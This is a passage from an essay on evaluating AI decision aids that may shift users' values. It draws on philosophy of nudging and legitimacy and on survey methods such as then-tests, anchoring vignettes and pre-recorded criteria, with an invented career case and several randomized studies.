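Sunstein thinks the criterion works well for people like Luke and Ted, and that there are a great many such people. He concedes that it does not pick out one answer for Thomas, so the doctor has to ask more directly which outcome would be better for Thomas, or look at what well-informed people choose. The criterion still rules out any nudge that leaves people unhappy with the result. Sunstein admits that it may not be entirely comforting if a nudge meets the criterion because it changed its targets' preferences, and he recalls the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero loves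 Big Brother.

Sugden replies that Thomas's contentment is less stable than it seems. Suppose Thomas agrees to the operation and then, shortly before surgery, reads a medical website that describes the same facts from the opposite side. He may now wish he had declined. Because his judgment depends on which description he has just read, it can't settle which description the doctor should have given him. The same problem affects follow-up surveys of AI users. A person who answers inside the app, with the aid's summary of their values on the screen, may approve of a choice that they would question away from the app.

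The two also disagreed about how common Ted's situation is. Sunstein surveyed about 200 people online, asking whether they had any issue with self-control, and 70% said they did. Sugden replied that the question set a very low bar and that it nudged respondents by first telling them that many people believe they have such an issue. He would rather see how many people use restraints when offered them, such as the "panic button" that locks online gamblers out of their accounts. At one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, the button locked about 3,000 accounts a week.

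Thomas's predicament is more serious when the choice changes the chooser's life. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the criterion may give no unique answer for transformative experiences, because people might be happy with whichever option they chose. They think direct measures of welfare might settle such cases, despite serious doubts about whether the goods can be compared. Readers interpret the pair's 2019 paper differently. Pettigrew presents it as a warning that the criterion often goes wrong when a nudge changes people's values, while Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, present it as a defence of nudges that people assent to afterwards.

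If a user would have been equally glad whether they stayed in their old job or left it, their gladness is little evidence of whether the aid guided them well. Career decisions may often be like this. An evaluator then has to decide explicitly which of the person's possible judgments should count, and there are four main rules for doing so.

### One user, two sets of standards

An invented case lets us compare the rules. Nadia, an accountant, has to choose between her secure, well-paid job and one at a small charity that pays much less. Before using an AI aid, she rates the life she would have in each job from 0 to 10. The aid never tells her what to do, but in session after session it asks what her work means to her. She joins the charity, and six months later she rates both lives again. Without the aid, she would have stayed in her old job and her ratings would not have changed.

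| | Staying in the old post | Joining the charity |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia before using the aid | 7 | 5 |
| Nadia six months after joining the charity | 4 | 9 |
| Nadia six months later, had she never used the aid | 7 | 5 |

A follow-up survey would record only the 9. What the evaluator should make of that number depends on the rule.

### Letting the earlier standards decide

By the standards Nadia held at the start, the aid led her to choose the worse option, 5 against 7. Judging by her initial standards is attractive because they are fixed before the first session begins, so the aid cannot influence them. For the same reason, holding standards at their unaided level was the cautious convention for the choice effect.

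The rule also counts every improvement in someone's standards as a loss. Sunstein describes Jonathan, who liked talking on his phone while driving until vivid warnings changed his mind. He now can't imagine why anyone would do it, but by his earlier standards the warnings made his life worse. Many people turn to an aid because they doubt their own priorities, and it would be odd to hold them to those priorities.

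Other users have no settled priorities to hold them to. Pettigrew points out that many people have never thought carefully about how much weight to give the future relative to the present. They will still fill in a questionnaire about pay and security, but their answers may reflect a passing mood.

Nadia's early 5 may also reflect ignorance. She had never worked at a charity, and if she expected the work to be dull but found it absorbing, a 6 might better fit her old priorities given what she now knows. An evaluator who uses this rule should apply the earlier values to the later information, or they will mistake the effect of new facts for a corrupted standard.

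### Letting the later standards decide

Nadia's choice was a clear success by her present standards, 9 against 4. There is a decent argument for accepting her judgment, since she now knows both jobs from experience and it seems presumptuous to overrule her on behalf of a person she no longer is. Follow-up surveys also use present standards by default, whether or not anyone has decided that they should.

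Pettigrew's Happy Parent example shows what is wrong with judging a nudge by whether people endorse it afterwards. Someone prefers a life without children but knows from talking to parents that, if they adopted a child, they would love the child and their preference would reverse. The government nudges them into adopting. When asked afterwards, they are delighted, so the nudge passes. Yet the government pushed them toward a goal they did not have, knowing that the nudge would lead them to have it.

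The philosopher Elizabeth Harman has examined the same pattern of reasoning when people use it on themselves, in the form "I'll be glad I did it". It works well enough for someone deciding whether to leave the sofa for a run on a cold night, but badly for Deborah, in a case that Pettigrew adapts from Harman. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. If she conceives now, she will be glad she didn't wait, because she will love that particular child and would not exchange them for any other, but that is no reason to conceive now.

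The rule perversely lets an AI aid score higher the more power it has to change people. An aid that made its users love whatever they chose would get full marks.

Satisfaction can hide a change of standards in less dramatic cases too. Fabian and Dold discuss a proposal to give cafeteria customers smaller plates, which its proponents said would correct a visual illusion that makes people take too much food. Customers were just as satisfied with the smaller plates. But people also judge from the size of a plate how much it is normal to eat, so the change may have put social pressure on customers who were under no illusion, and the satisfaction scores are consistent with either explanation.

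### Counting both, with weights

An obvious fix is to require approval both before and after the change. The Happy Parent's nudge and the aid's influence on Nadia then fail this test, since both people would have objected beforehand.

Pettigrew argues that even this is too weak, using a case called the Unhappy Parent. A person slightly prefers to have a child, valuing life as a parent at 128 and a childless life at 120. Having a child would lower the value they put on everything, and they would then value their life as a parent at 12 and the childless alternative at 8. They prefer parenthood both before and after, so a nudge toward it passes at both times, although by their own reckoning it leads to a far worse life. An AI aid could have a similar effect if it taught its users to find fault with every option.

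His solution treats a person as a series of selves, past, present and future, and the self that makes a decision as acting for all of them. He calls the value that one self places on a possible life its local utility. The global utility of that life, which should guide the decision, is a weighted average of the local utilities of the selves who would live it. In his examples, the present self gets a weight of three quarters and the future self one quarter. Applied to Nadia before she uses the aid, that gives:

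- Joining the charity: (3/4 × 5) + (1/4 × 9) = 6
- Staying: (3/4 × 7) + (1/4 × 7) = 7

The 4 she later gives her old job doesn't enter the calculation, because she gives that rating only after leaving. If she stays, she values staying at 7 throughout.

Six months after joining the charity, if Nadia again gives three quarters of the weight to her present self, the charity scores (1/4 × 5) + (3/4 × 9) = 8, which beats the other option's 7. But Pettigrew requires an option to win at both times, and the charity lost before she used the aid, so steering her to it fails the test. The result depends on the weights. If she gave her two selves equal weight, the options would tie at 7, and if she gave the later self more than half, the charity would win at both times.

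With the same weights, the Unhappy Parent's nudge fails, 99 against 120. But the Happy Parent's nudge passes, 38 against 12, because Pettigrew supposes that the parent will value life with the child at 128, up from 8 beforehand. He had used this same nudge to show that Thaler and Sunstein's criterion goes wrong. With those numbers, it passes if the future self gets any weight above one thirtieth. A strong enough later feeling can outweigh almost any earlier reluctance, which is worrying when the thing being evaluated may have produced that feeling. A scale that stops at 10 limits this effect, though adding the ratings still requires a 9 to mean the same before and after.

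The evaluator also has to find the weights. Pettigrew thinks people owe some weight to each of their selves, except one whose values they find morally abhorrent, and may owe more to a future self whom the decision will especially affect. Beyond that, they are free to choose the weights. People tend to give less weight to a future self they don't recognize, and an evaluator could estimate the weights from what they say about that self and from their past choices. With an AI aid, the evaluator has to make this estimate before the first session, because an aid that helps Nadia picture herself at the charity may make that future self more familiar, and so raise its weight while changing her standards.

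Many people will not have set any weights. Pettigrew asks whether a government may then nudge someone toward a life that they would have rejected if they had thought it through. He believes it may not. He objects to the power of the government, or perhaps of any actor with great power over people's lives, to shape what citizens want, and he compares such nudges to party propaganda in schools. He does not rest this objection on autonomy. On one popular account, people are autonomous if they endorse their ends after reflecting on how they came to have them, and the nudged parent does that. A company whose assistant advises millions of people might count as such a powerful actor, although its users can stop using the app, which citizens can't do with a government.

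### Asking how the new standard came about

The remaining rule counts the later standard only if it formed through an acceptable process. The evaluator accepts Nadia's 9 if she came to value meaningful work through such a process, and otherwise uses her earlier standards. Of the four rules, this one best matches how people ordinarily judge changes of mind, but the evaluator still has to decide what makes a process acceptable.

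Fabian and Dold offer one answer. They want to know which preferences are enough a person's own to justify a nudge, and they list seven signs:

- The person has learned the preference by choosing, seeing how it felt and adjusting.
- The preference serves some larger goal.
- It belongs to a coherent identity.
- Acting on it feels much as the person expected.
- They make the same choice repeatedly.
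- They now do so without much thought.
- It takes little willpower.

A preference need not show all seven signs. Most people's taste in music would show several, and a school-leaver's choice of degree very few. Nadia's new priority shows few because she has acted on it only once and after long deliberation, and the same would be true of any major, unrepeated decision. The signs are also better evidence of how settled a preference is than of where it came from, since the preferences of someone who has belonged to a sect for ten years could show all seven.

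The philosopher Bernard Williams considered how people come to accept a state's power. He held that a state's power is legitimate only if the state offers its subjects a justification they can accept. Under his critical theory principle, their acceptance does not count if the state used its coercive power to produce it, for instance by brainwashing them through the media it controls. *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac, 2022) quotes a related passage from Williams's *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), which does not mention coercion. Williams writes there that if people learn that they accept a moral claim solely because somebody's power made them accept it, they "will have no reason to go on accepting it".

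Self-ratification is a problem because it is circular. Williams imagined people who believe their social system is just because their instructors taught them so, and who trust the instructors because the system gives them their authority. Neither the belief nor the trust has any independent support. Nadia's endorsement of the aid is circular in the same way. She approves of her choice because it gives her meaningful work, and she thinks the aid served her well because it led her there, but she puts meaning first because of the aid.

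Williams wanted his principle to expose hidden domination. Aytac argues that it instead exposes a faulty way of forming beliefs, which can occur even where nobody dominates the believer. His example is a ruler who discriminates against one group, the outsiders. The discrimination gives everyone else, the insiders, a strong sense of shared identity with the ruler, and they accept her rule purely because of that feeling. Her power produced their acceptance, so by Williams's principle the acceptance does not count. Yet she coerces only the outsiders, and she may well share the insiders' bias, in which case she isn't manipulating them either. Aytac compares the insiders to a passer-by who sees a police officer arrest an attacker, feels safer and grows careless. The officer's use of force influences the passer-by without coercing them.

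This matters for AI aids because they coerce nobody. If the principle tested for domination, an aid would pass automatically, since its users can ignore it or stop using it. If Aytac is right that it tests whether people have good grounds for what they accept, it applies to Nadia as much as to the subjects of a state. Her evaluator doesn't need to show that the aid wronged her, only to decide whether her 9 is good evidence, and circularity weakens that evidence even if everyone involved meant well.

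Aytac would amend the principle to disqualify people's acceptance only if the power also acts on them, directly or indirectly. That makes sense for a theory of when states are legitimate. An evaluator should keep the original version, because the amendment would raise the question of whether a chat assistant has power over its users, and the answer would not change how much their approval proves.

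The word "solely" also matters, since few users hold a standard only because an aid produced it. Nadia also has six months of experience, new colleagues and perhaps an old wish to do something useful. The principle then reduces the value of her approval, depending on how much of her new standard she would still hold without the aid.

### The disclosure test

Williams's remark about what happens when people learn the source of their belief suggests a practical check, the disclosure test. The evaluator tells people how an influence shaped their approval and asks whether they still approve.

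Nadia's evaluator might tell her that the aid raised meaning in nearly every session and pay in very few, and that most of its users moved pay from first place to third while similar people without the aid did not. This information has to be specific and true, so the evaluator must already have established what the aid does. The evaluator should then ask her separately whether she still thinks meaning should come first, whether she is still glad she took the job, and whether she is glad that the aid influenced her. Pettigrew notes that people can be glad of a choice and still object to the nudge that led to it, because they want to direct their own lives, mistakes included.

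If Nadia says she had thought the new priority was her own idea, and that she now wants her old job back, her earlier approval loses most of its value as evidence. If she says she still approves, the evaluator learns much less, because she is judging by the same standards that are under evaluation. Someone who has learned to put meaning first will probably think that whatever taught her to do so did her a favour. Pettigrew's nudged parent would also endorse the nudge after being told everything, and by the end of *1984* Winston Smith would endorse what was done to him.

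The test can therefore discredit an approval but can hardly confirm one. People may keep an attitude after learning where it came from, as the debriefed users of slanted writing assistants did. Even a withdrawal needs careful interpretation, because someone who hates the idea of being steered may drop a good standard out of resentment.

One way to make the test more informative is to ask people who still approve for their reasons and have others judge whether those reasons would persuade someone who had never used the aid. Fluent reasons are not enough, since participants in the choice-blindness experiments gave them for choices they had not made.

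### The objection from education

If approval is suspect whenever an influence has shaped the standards behind it, then approval shaped by schooling seems suspect too. The political philosopher Newey raises this objection to Williams in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loops* (2019). The state compels children to attend school and decides what they learn there, and school teaches them habits of obedience along with the curriculum. They also learn Boyle's Law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, and nobody thinks the law is false, or a pupil's belief in it worthless, because the lesson was compulsory.

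Newey also objects to Williams's test, which asks whether people would still accept the regime if its force had not acted on them. If the regime indoctrinated a citizen as a child, we can imagine histories without the indoctrination in which the citizen rejects the regime, and others in which they come to support it anyway. Newey sees no clear way to decide which of these histories to consult, and he suspects that people answer according to the politics they already have.

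The Boyle's Law example gives part of the reply. A pupil can check the law with a syringe and a pressure gauge, so the belief has support beyond the school that caused it. Williams imagined people asking whether they have any independent way of assessing their instructors. The evaluator likewise needs to ask whether anything besides the aid supports the new standard, and knowing that the aid caused it doesn't answer that question.

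We can't measure whether meaning matters more than money, but the claim can still get some support from outside. Nadia may hold her new priority through a bad winter at the charity, or it may fit commitments she had long before she opened the app. She may also be able to defend it to a sister who thinks the change is crazy. Pupils have more of these outside checks, because they have many teachers who disagree with one another and parents who disagree with the teachers. Someone who takes every serious question to the same assistant, alone, has fewer.

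Newey's complaint about imaginary histories is hard to answer for a single citizen but easier for a group, because an evaluator who assigns an aid at random can see how many people come to hold the standard without it. The result is an average, so it can't show whether Nadia would have changed her mind without the aid.

The remaining part of the objection is that a pupil's gratitude often can't prove the teaching was good. An evaluator can accept this, because calling an approval weak evidence doesn't condemn whatever produced it.

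These arguments favour a mixed procedure over any single rule. The evaluator can report both results, 5 against 7 by the earlier standards and 9 against 4 by the later ones, and count the later result in the aid's favour only to the extent that the new standard has support independent of the aid. The evaluator should write down what will qualify as support before the ratings come in, because someone who likes the aid is likely to judge Nadia's new priorities wise.

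### The anchoring problem

An aid that remembers its users faces the same choice of rule while it is giving advice. The philosopher Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, considers personalized AI advisors meant to help people live better by their own standards rather than by a fixed creed. The advisor he imagines keeps one picture of the user as they are and another of who they would like to become, and gives advice meant to bring the two closer together. What he calls the anchoring problem is whether the advisor should "drop anchor" and hold users to the values they started with, or "chase the horizon" and follow whatever they value now. The first option lets the earlier standards decide, and the second lets the later ones decide. Lang rejects both as blanket policies, because always using the earlier standards would prevent the advisor from recognizing real growth,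 while always using the later ones would lead it to indulge every excuse.

He illustrates the problem with a lapsed vegetarian who asks whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has offered. The advisor appeals to the user's hope of giving up meat again, and the user replies that this isn't who they are. Lang sees three possible explanations:

- The advisor's picture of the user was wrong from the start.
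- The picture was right, but the user's values have since changed.
- The picture is still right, and the user is denying it out of weakness of will or lack of self-knowledge.

A user who says "I never thought that" suggests that the advisor's picture of them was wrong, and one who says "I no longer think that" suggests a real change, but a person making excuses can say either. Lang proposes a remedy he calls co-reasoning, in which the advisor and the user owe each other reasons. If a user announces a sudden, major and poorly explained change of values, the advisor asks for more justification than it would for a small, well-explained one. It cannot veto the change, but it can decline to update its picture of the user until the user has justified the change adequately.

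His list leaves out the possibility that the advisor changed the user's values. He discusses this separately as the "interference problem" and acknowledges that people may trust the advisor's description of them over their own and change to match it, so that a false description becomes true. He thinks the risk is manageable if users can decide how forcefully the advisor engages with them and the default is cautious. He adds that advertisers, friends and family already influence people's values, often without their consent.

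That may be too relaxed, because co-reasoning would not catch a change that the advisor caused. If months of conversation had talked Nadia into putting meaning first, she could explain her new values clearly and give good reasons for them, and the advisor would accept her account. Asking for reasons could even entrench the change, as it seems to have done in the Lund experiment on political attitudes. Lang makes a philosophical argument and has not tested such an advisor.

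In his scheme the advisor also judges whether a change it may have caused is genuine, then revises its picture of the user to match. An evaluator who later wants to know what Nadia valued at the beginning may not find it in that picture.

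## Recording users' standards before they use the aid

Asking Nadia now would be the easiest way to learn what she valued before she used the aid, but she would answer from memory, and people misremember their own earlier states in ways that would mislead an evaluator.

### How people misremember their earlier selves

In 1984 the psychologists Michael Conway and Michael Ross studied students who had signed up for a study skills course. Some took the course, while others went on a waiting list as the control group. The students rated their study skills at the start, and after the course the researchers asked them to recall those ratings as accurately as they could. Students who had taken the course remembered rating themselves lower than they had. They also thought they had improved more than the control group, but their grades were no better. Schwarz (2007), in *Retrospective and Concurrent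 Self-Reports*, notes that the course did not raise the students' skills on any objective measure, and that they misremembered their ratings despite incentives to be accurate. According to MindGlitch's *Change Bias*, a popular web page and so a weak source, the control group recalled their ratings correctly. If so, the passage of time can't explain the error.

Schwarz's explanation is that people remember past feelings and self-assessments poorly, so they start from the present and ask whether they have any reason to think things used to be different. The students had a reason, because they had just taken a course that was supposed to help. People who can think of no such reason assume that little has changed. When chronic pain patients recalled the previous week's pain, their answers were closer to the pain they felt when they recalled it than their daily diaries justified, and people make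 similar errors about their past income and drinking.

Either error could distort a follow-up survey of an AI aid. Users who don't realize that the aid influenced them tend to report that they always had their present priorities, which hides the aid's effect on their standards. If users instead credit the aid with clearing their heads, they tend to remember having been more confused than they were, which makes the aid seem more helpful than it was. *From chump to champ* (2001) found that people are more critical of their distant past selves than of their present selves, even when ratings made at the time show no improvement. The theory it tested predicts that this tendency is stronger for qualities that matter more to people, and the standards by which someone judges a career probably matter a good deal to them.

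### Response shift

If users write down their standards before using the aid, the evaluator doesn't have to rely on their memories. But a later answer may not mean the same thing, even if its words or number are the same. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* describes a 1979 evaluation by the psychologist George Howard and his colleagues of a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, yet told interviewers that the programme had done them good. Howard's team suspected that the participants' internal standard for dogmatism had changed, and called this a response shift. Howard (1980), in *Response-Shift Bias*, warned that the problem can invalidate even randomized experiments. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but the treatment can still change how one group answers the questionnaire.

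Health researchers now mostly use a broader definition that Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz proposed in 1999. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* gives it as a change in what a person's self-evaluation means, which can take three forms. They correspond roughly to the rating habits, values and criteria that make up a person's standards. These examples with AI aids are invented:

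- **A moved scale (recalibration).** A man asks an aid whether to move to another city. It tells him at length how badly such moves often go. He moves, and gives his new life an 8, though he would have called the same life a 6 before he heard those stories.
- **Reordered priorities (reprioritization).** A woman looking for a flat uses an aid that asks about her journey to work every time she describes a property. She used to care most about space and now cares most about a short commute.
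- **A redefined concept (reconceptualization).** A man is deciding whether to look after his father at home. By a "good decision" he used to mean one that turned out well. After many conversations about his reasons, he means one that he can explain, and he goes on calling his decision good when the arrangement fails.

Similar cases occur in medicine. The qualitative studies reviewed in *Response shifting* linked shifts in patients' scales to comparisons with people in poorer health or with their own earlier condition. These comparisons resemble the stories the man heard about other people's moves. Reordered priorities and redefined concepts often occurred together in these studies, so an evaluator should not expect the three forms to be clearly separate.

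An evaluator should correct for changes in how a person uses the rating scale when their opinion has stayed the same. Reordered priorities and redefined concepts are changes in what the person thinks, so correcting for them would hide what the evaluator wants to find.

### The then-test

Howard's team proposed a remedy, the then-test. When people complete the later questionnaire, they also rate their earlier state again, from their present point of view. The two ratings should then use the same internal scale. *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* illustrates this with a patient called Bill, who rated his pain as 8 before radiotherapy and 5 afterwards. Looking back, he thinks the 8 was too high and should have been a 6. The calculations are:

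- Ordinary improvement = first rating − later rating = 8 − 5 = 3
- Response shift = first rating − then-test rating = 8 − 6 = 2
- Corrected improvement = then-test rating − later rating = 6 − 5 = 1

The then-test attributes the whole difference between the first rating and the then-test rating to a change of scale. The Conway and Ross experiment shows why that is unsafe. If a student rates her skills at 5 both before and after a useless course, but afterward rates her earlier skills at 3, the then-test would show a 2-point improvement that the first rating had concealed, even though she had not improved. Only evidence outside her self-ratings, such as her grades, could reveal the mistake, and no comparable evidence exists for a person's priorities.

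The then-test assumes that people judge their past and present in the same frame of mind and remember the past correctly. Neither assumption held up in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, in which researchers asked patients to describe how they arrived at their answers. Patients' reasoning generally differed more between the later questionnaire and the then-test, which they completed close together, than between the first questionnaire and the later one. They also often described their initial condition differently than they had at the time.

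Other studies agree that memory is a problem but not about how large it is or which way it works:

- Among the patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in *Minimal important differences and response shift in health-related quality of life*, those whose pain had worsened remembered having had less pain at the start than they had reported, by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. That fits a belief that things must once have been better. But patients whose pain had not changed also remembered less, by 6.4 points, so a belief in change can't be the whole explanation.
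- *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change*, a study of older hospital patients, attributes much of the disagreement between measured and perceived change to faulty recall.
- The medical students in *Assessment of two different types of bias* rated their initial skills slightly lower in retrospect, and lower still when they could compare past and present ratings directly. The researchers considered the distortion small enough to ignore when judging a course.
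- Participants in the technical courses studied in *Quality Assessment and Modulating Factors on Self-Regulatory Behavior in Peer-Assisted Medical Learning* usually made the opposite adjustment. Their retrospective ratings differed significantly from their original ones on 23 of 35 skills, and on 22 of those they remembered having been better.

Because the error can go either way, an evaluator can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount. Nimon, Zigarmi and Allen (2011) got their most biased results when the then-test questions sat beside the questions about the present, which is also the most convenient layout. An evaluator who uses the then-test should put it on a separate page and treat any difference from the first rating as a sign that the user's scale or memory has changed.

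### Anchoring vignettes

Another way to detect a moved scale is to have everyone rate the same fictional people. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) developed this method for comparing countries in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. They quote the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people in Kerala, the Indian state with the highest life expectancy, report far more illness than people in Bihar, where life expectancy is low. Kerala's residents are presumably quicker to count a complaint as an illness. The researchers therefore ask people to rate both themselves and several people described in short vignettes. Since everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in the vignette ratings reveal differences in how people use the scale. Harvard's *Anchoring Vignettes (II)* gives an example from mobility research, in which respondents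 rate Paul, who runs 20 km twice a week, and Mary, who jogs 4 km twice a week.

For an AI aid, the evaluator would have the same people rate the same vignettes before and after using it. Suppose the researchers in the invented career study had done this with three fictional career choices and obtained these averages:

| | Aid users before | Aid users six months later | Control group, both times |
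|---|---|---|---|
| Choice that is poor in every respect | 3 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Choice that is middling in every respect | 5 | 6.5 | 5 |
| Choice that is good in every respect | 7 | 8.5 | 7 |
| Their own choice | not yet made | 7.5 | 6.0 |

The fictional choices did not change, but the users now rate each one 1.5 points higher. Subtracting 1.5 from their 7.5 leaves 6.0, the control group's figure, so the whole gap between the groups came from a change in how the users rate. If those ratings had risen by only 0.3, the corrected figure would be 7.2 and most of the gap would remain.

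Subtraction assumes that a point means the same amount everywhere on the scale. King and colleagues avoid this assumption with a simpler correction that replaces each self-rating with its position among that person's vignette ratings. A self-rating of 7.5 against vignette ratings of 4.5, 6.5 and 8.5 falls between the middling choice and the good one, and so does a 6.0 against 3, 5 and 7. The groups are equal by this method too.

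The method makes two assumptions. The first, which King and colleagues call response consistency, is that people use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the fictional people. This assumption fails if users are more indulgent towards their own choices than towards a stranger's. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands each vignette in the same way. *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* found that pictures seemed to satisfy response consistency better than written descriptions, but that differing interpretations remained a problem for both.

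Vignette equivalence is harder to satisfy for career choices than for mobility. How far Mary can jog is a fact, whereas how good her career choice was depends partly on the rater's priorities. The fictional choices in the table are therefore poor, middling or good in every respect, so that reordering priorities should hardly affect their ratings. The evaluator can add vignettes whose good points conflict, such as a fascinating job with poor pay and a dull one with excellent pay. If users later rate the fascinating job higher and the dull one lower, but the other vignettes the same, their priorities have changed but their scale has not. If the evaluator averaged all the vignettes together, the two changes could cancel out.

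### Testing whether two groups use a scale alike

Statistical tests can look for the same problem without vignettes if the questionnaire has several questions on one subject. The idea comes from educational testing, where researchers check whether equally able pupils from different groups have the same chance of answering a question correctly. When the chances differ, the question shows differential item functioning. For the Decision Regret Scale, the evaluator would match users with control-group members who have the same total score and then compare their answers to each question. If users agree much more often than their matches that "The decision was a wise one", that question works differently for them, perhaps because the aid has changed what they mean by "wise".

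These tests don't depend on anyone's memory, and they can detect some redefined concepts that a then-test would miss. But King and colleagues point out that comparing each question with the average of the others assumes that the others are sound. If an aid made its users answer all five questions half a point more favourably, the users would look like people with less regret, and no question would stand out. The tests therefore work best alongside vignettes, which can detect a uniform shift. The tests also need far more people than a small pilot study can offer.

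### Judging a choice by two sets of criteria

Vignettes show whether a user's scale or priorities have changed, but not whether the change matters for that user's own choice. To find out, the evaluator can record each user's criteria before they use the aid, then later have them judge the choice by both those criteria and their current ones.

Before the first session, the user fills in a form on which they:

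1. Describe the decision and the options they are considering.
2. List the criteria that matter to them, with a sentence on what each one means.
3. Divide 100 points among the criteria according to their importance.
4. Write down what would lead them to call the choice a mistake, as concretely as they can. "I have had to borrow money from my sister" is better than "I am unhappy".
5. Rate the vignettes.

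The evaluator stores the form where neither the user nor the aid can see it. An aid that could read it might learn to describe every option in the user's own terms.

At the follow-up, the user first states their present criteria and points without seeing the old form. They then score each option from 0 to 10 on every criterion from either list, using what they know now. The answer choices must be the same both times, because they influence people's answers. Schwarz describes a German study of 60 psychiatric patients who reported how often they had each of 17 symptoms. When the choices covered high frequencies, 62% reported average frequencies above twice a month, compared with 39% when the choices covered low frequencies.

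The evaluator averages the scores twice, weighting them once by the recorded points and once by the present ones. The user sees the old form only after this, and then says whether anything on their list of mistakes has happened and why their criteria have changed.

Nadia's form might look like this:

| | Points before using the aid | Points six months later | Score for the charity | Score for the old post |
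|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and security | 80 | 20 | 5 | 8 |
| Meaningful work | 20 | 80 | 10 | 3 |
| **Total by recorded points** | | | 6 | 7 |
| **Total by present points** | | | 9 | 4 |

By the recorded points, the charity scores (0.8 × 5) + (0.2 × 10) = 6. Nadia rated life there at 5 before she went, so her new knowledge, judged by her old priorities, raises the rating by one point. The remaining three points, from 6 to 9, come from the change in her priorities. Comparing only her first and latest ratings would have combined the two effects.

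Comparing a user's judgment by their recorded criteria with their judgment by their present ones shows how much of their approval depends on changed criteria. In Nadia's case the change decides the outcome, because the charity loses by one point on her recorded criteria and wins by five on her present ones. If it had won on both, her changed priorities would not count against her approval. A user who has learned to expect more may instead approve by the recorded criteria and disapprove by the present ones.

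The evaluator can't tell from the gap what caused the change, since six months at a charity could have altered Nadia's priorities without the aid. Whether her earlier or later criteria should take precedence is a question about values that the evaluator has to answer separately.

The scores for each option need checking too. People tend to define excellence by their own traits. According to Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995), those who call themselves ambitious think ambition matters more in a leader than other people do. People also come to value what they have made sacrifices for. *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* gives the example of a lawyer who works hard to become a partner, finds the job disappointing and convinces herself that it is excellent. Nadia gave up a good salary to join the charity, so her 10 for meaningful work may be too high. The evaluator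 can check her pay against her payslips but has no similar way to check that 10.

### What can go wrong with the record

Some users will not know enough at the start to write sensible criteria. In *Developing a patient-centered outcome measure for complementary and alternative medicine therapies II*, patients surprised by their own improvement said things like "I never knew that I could feel like this". The researchers concluded that ratings made beforehand would be misleading and chose a retrospective format instead, the opposite of what this section recommends. They had a point, because nobody can properly weigh an experience they can't imagine, but their format is prone to the memory errors described above. It is better to keep the record and ask users at the follow-up which of their original criteria they now consider ignorant, and what they learned that showed this.

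The user's state of mind can also distort the record. Someone who fills in the form on the evening after a row with their manager may give 60 points to respect at work and hardly any to pay. The evaluator can have users complete the form twice, a week apart, before they start using the aid. If the points change a lot in that week, a similar change six months later is weak evidence that the aid had an effect.

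Vague criteria cause a different problem. "A job I enjoy" will fit almost any job the user ends up liking, so the recorded judgment will agree with the present one whatever has happened in between. The words can also stay the same while their meaning changes, so the user may not notice that a concept has been redefined. In the then-test interviews, respondents interpreted even a question about "trouble taking a short walk" in different ways. The sentence defining each criterion helps, and so does the list of mistakes, because whether Nadia has borrowed money from her sister doesn't depend on what she now means by "security".

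Finally, writing criteria down can change them, which is why Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions beforehand. A user who has given pay 80 points may defend that figure against a good argument from the aid. The form may itself help people decide, since many have never ranked what they want from a job. If the control group also fills it in, they may choose better than they otherwise would, making the AI aid look less useful than it is.

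To measure these effects, the evaluator can randomly choose half of the users and half of the control group to skip the form. Psychologists call this a Solomon four-group design. If people who skipped the form and people who filled it in give similar approval and vignette ratings at the end, the form probably had little effect. The design needs about twice as many participants for the same precision, and the evaluator has no recorded criteria for judging the choices of those who skipped the form.

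The record also shows only the standards a user holds on the day they write it. Someone who has talked to chat assistants about work for three years may already hold standards that those conversations helped to form, and will record them as their own.

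## Comparing users with people who did not have the aid

To find out whether the aid or something else changed Nadia's priorities, the evaluator needs to compare her with similar people who faced the same kind of decision without the aid.

The best way to find a comparison group is to assign the aid at random. The two groups then start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, and events such as a recession affect both. So if the 1.5-point gap in the invented career study is too large to be due to chance, access to the aid caused it. The trial does not show whether the aid improved people's choices or changed their standards, because each group rates its own choices by its own standards.

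### What people believe about the help they had

The control group is still worth having, because people are bad at judging how they would have done without the aid. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced programmers worked through 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They expected the tools to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the tools had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

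The trial had only sixteen participants and used tools from early 2025, so it is a poor guide to how much AI speeds up programmers today. The gap between what the participants believed and what the trial measured matters more for evaluating an AI aid. They were experts doing familiar work, and even after finishing the tasks they were wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down. Nadia is in a worse position, because timing her can't show how well she would have chosen without the aid.

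METR could also compare each programmer's times with and without AI, because using AI on one task does little to change how long the next takes without it. But if an aid changes someone's priorities during one decision, they bring the new priorities to the next, even if they make that decision without the aid. The evaluator therefore has to compare people who had the aid with people who did not.

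### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

The best-known case of grateful participants and disappointing results is a programme for boys in Massachusetts. Richard Clarke Cabot, a Harvard physician, believed that a devoted adult friend could keep a boy out of trouble. *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality 72 Years* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) describes how psychologists rated boys aged 5 to 13 on 142 variables and paired those who were most alike. A coin toss put one boy from each pair in the programme. Counsellors visited these boys about twice a month for an average of five and a half years, tutored them, took them on trips and advised their parents. The control group got no special services. The programme began in 1939 with 650 boys, shrank to 506 in 1942 because of wartime shortages, and ended in 1945.

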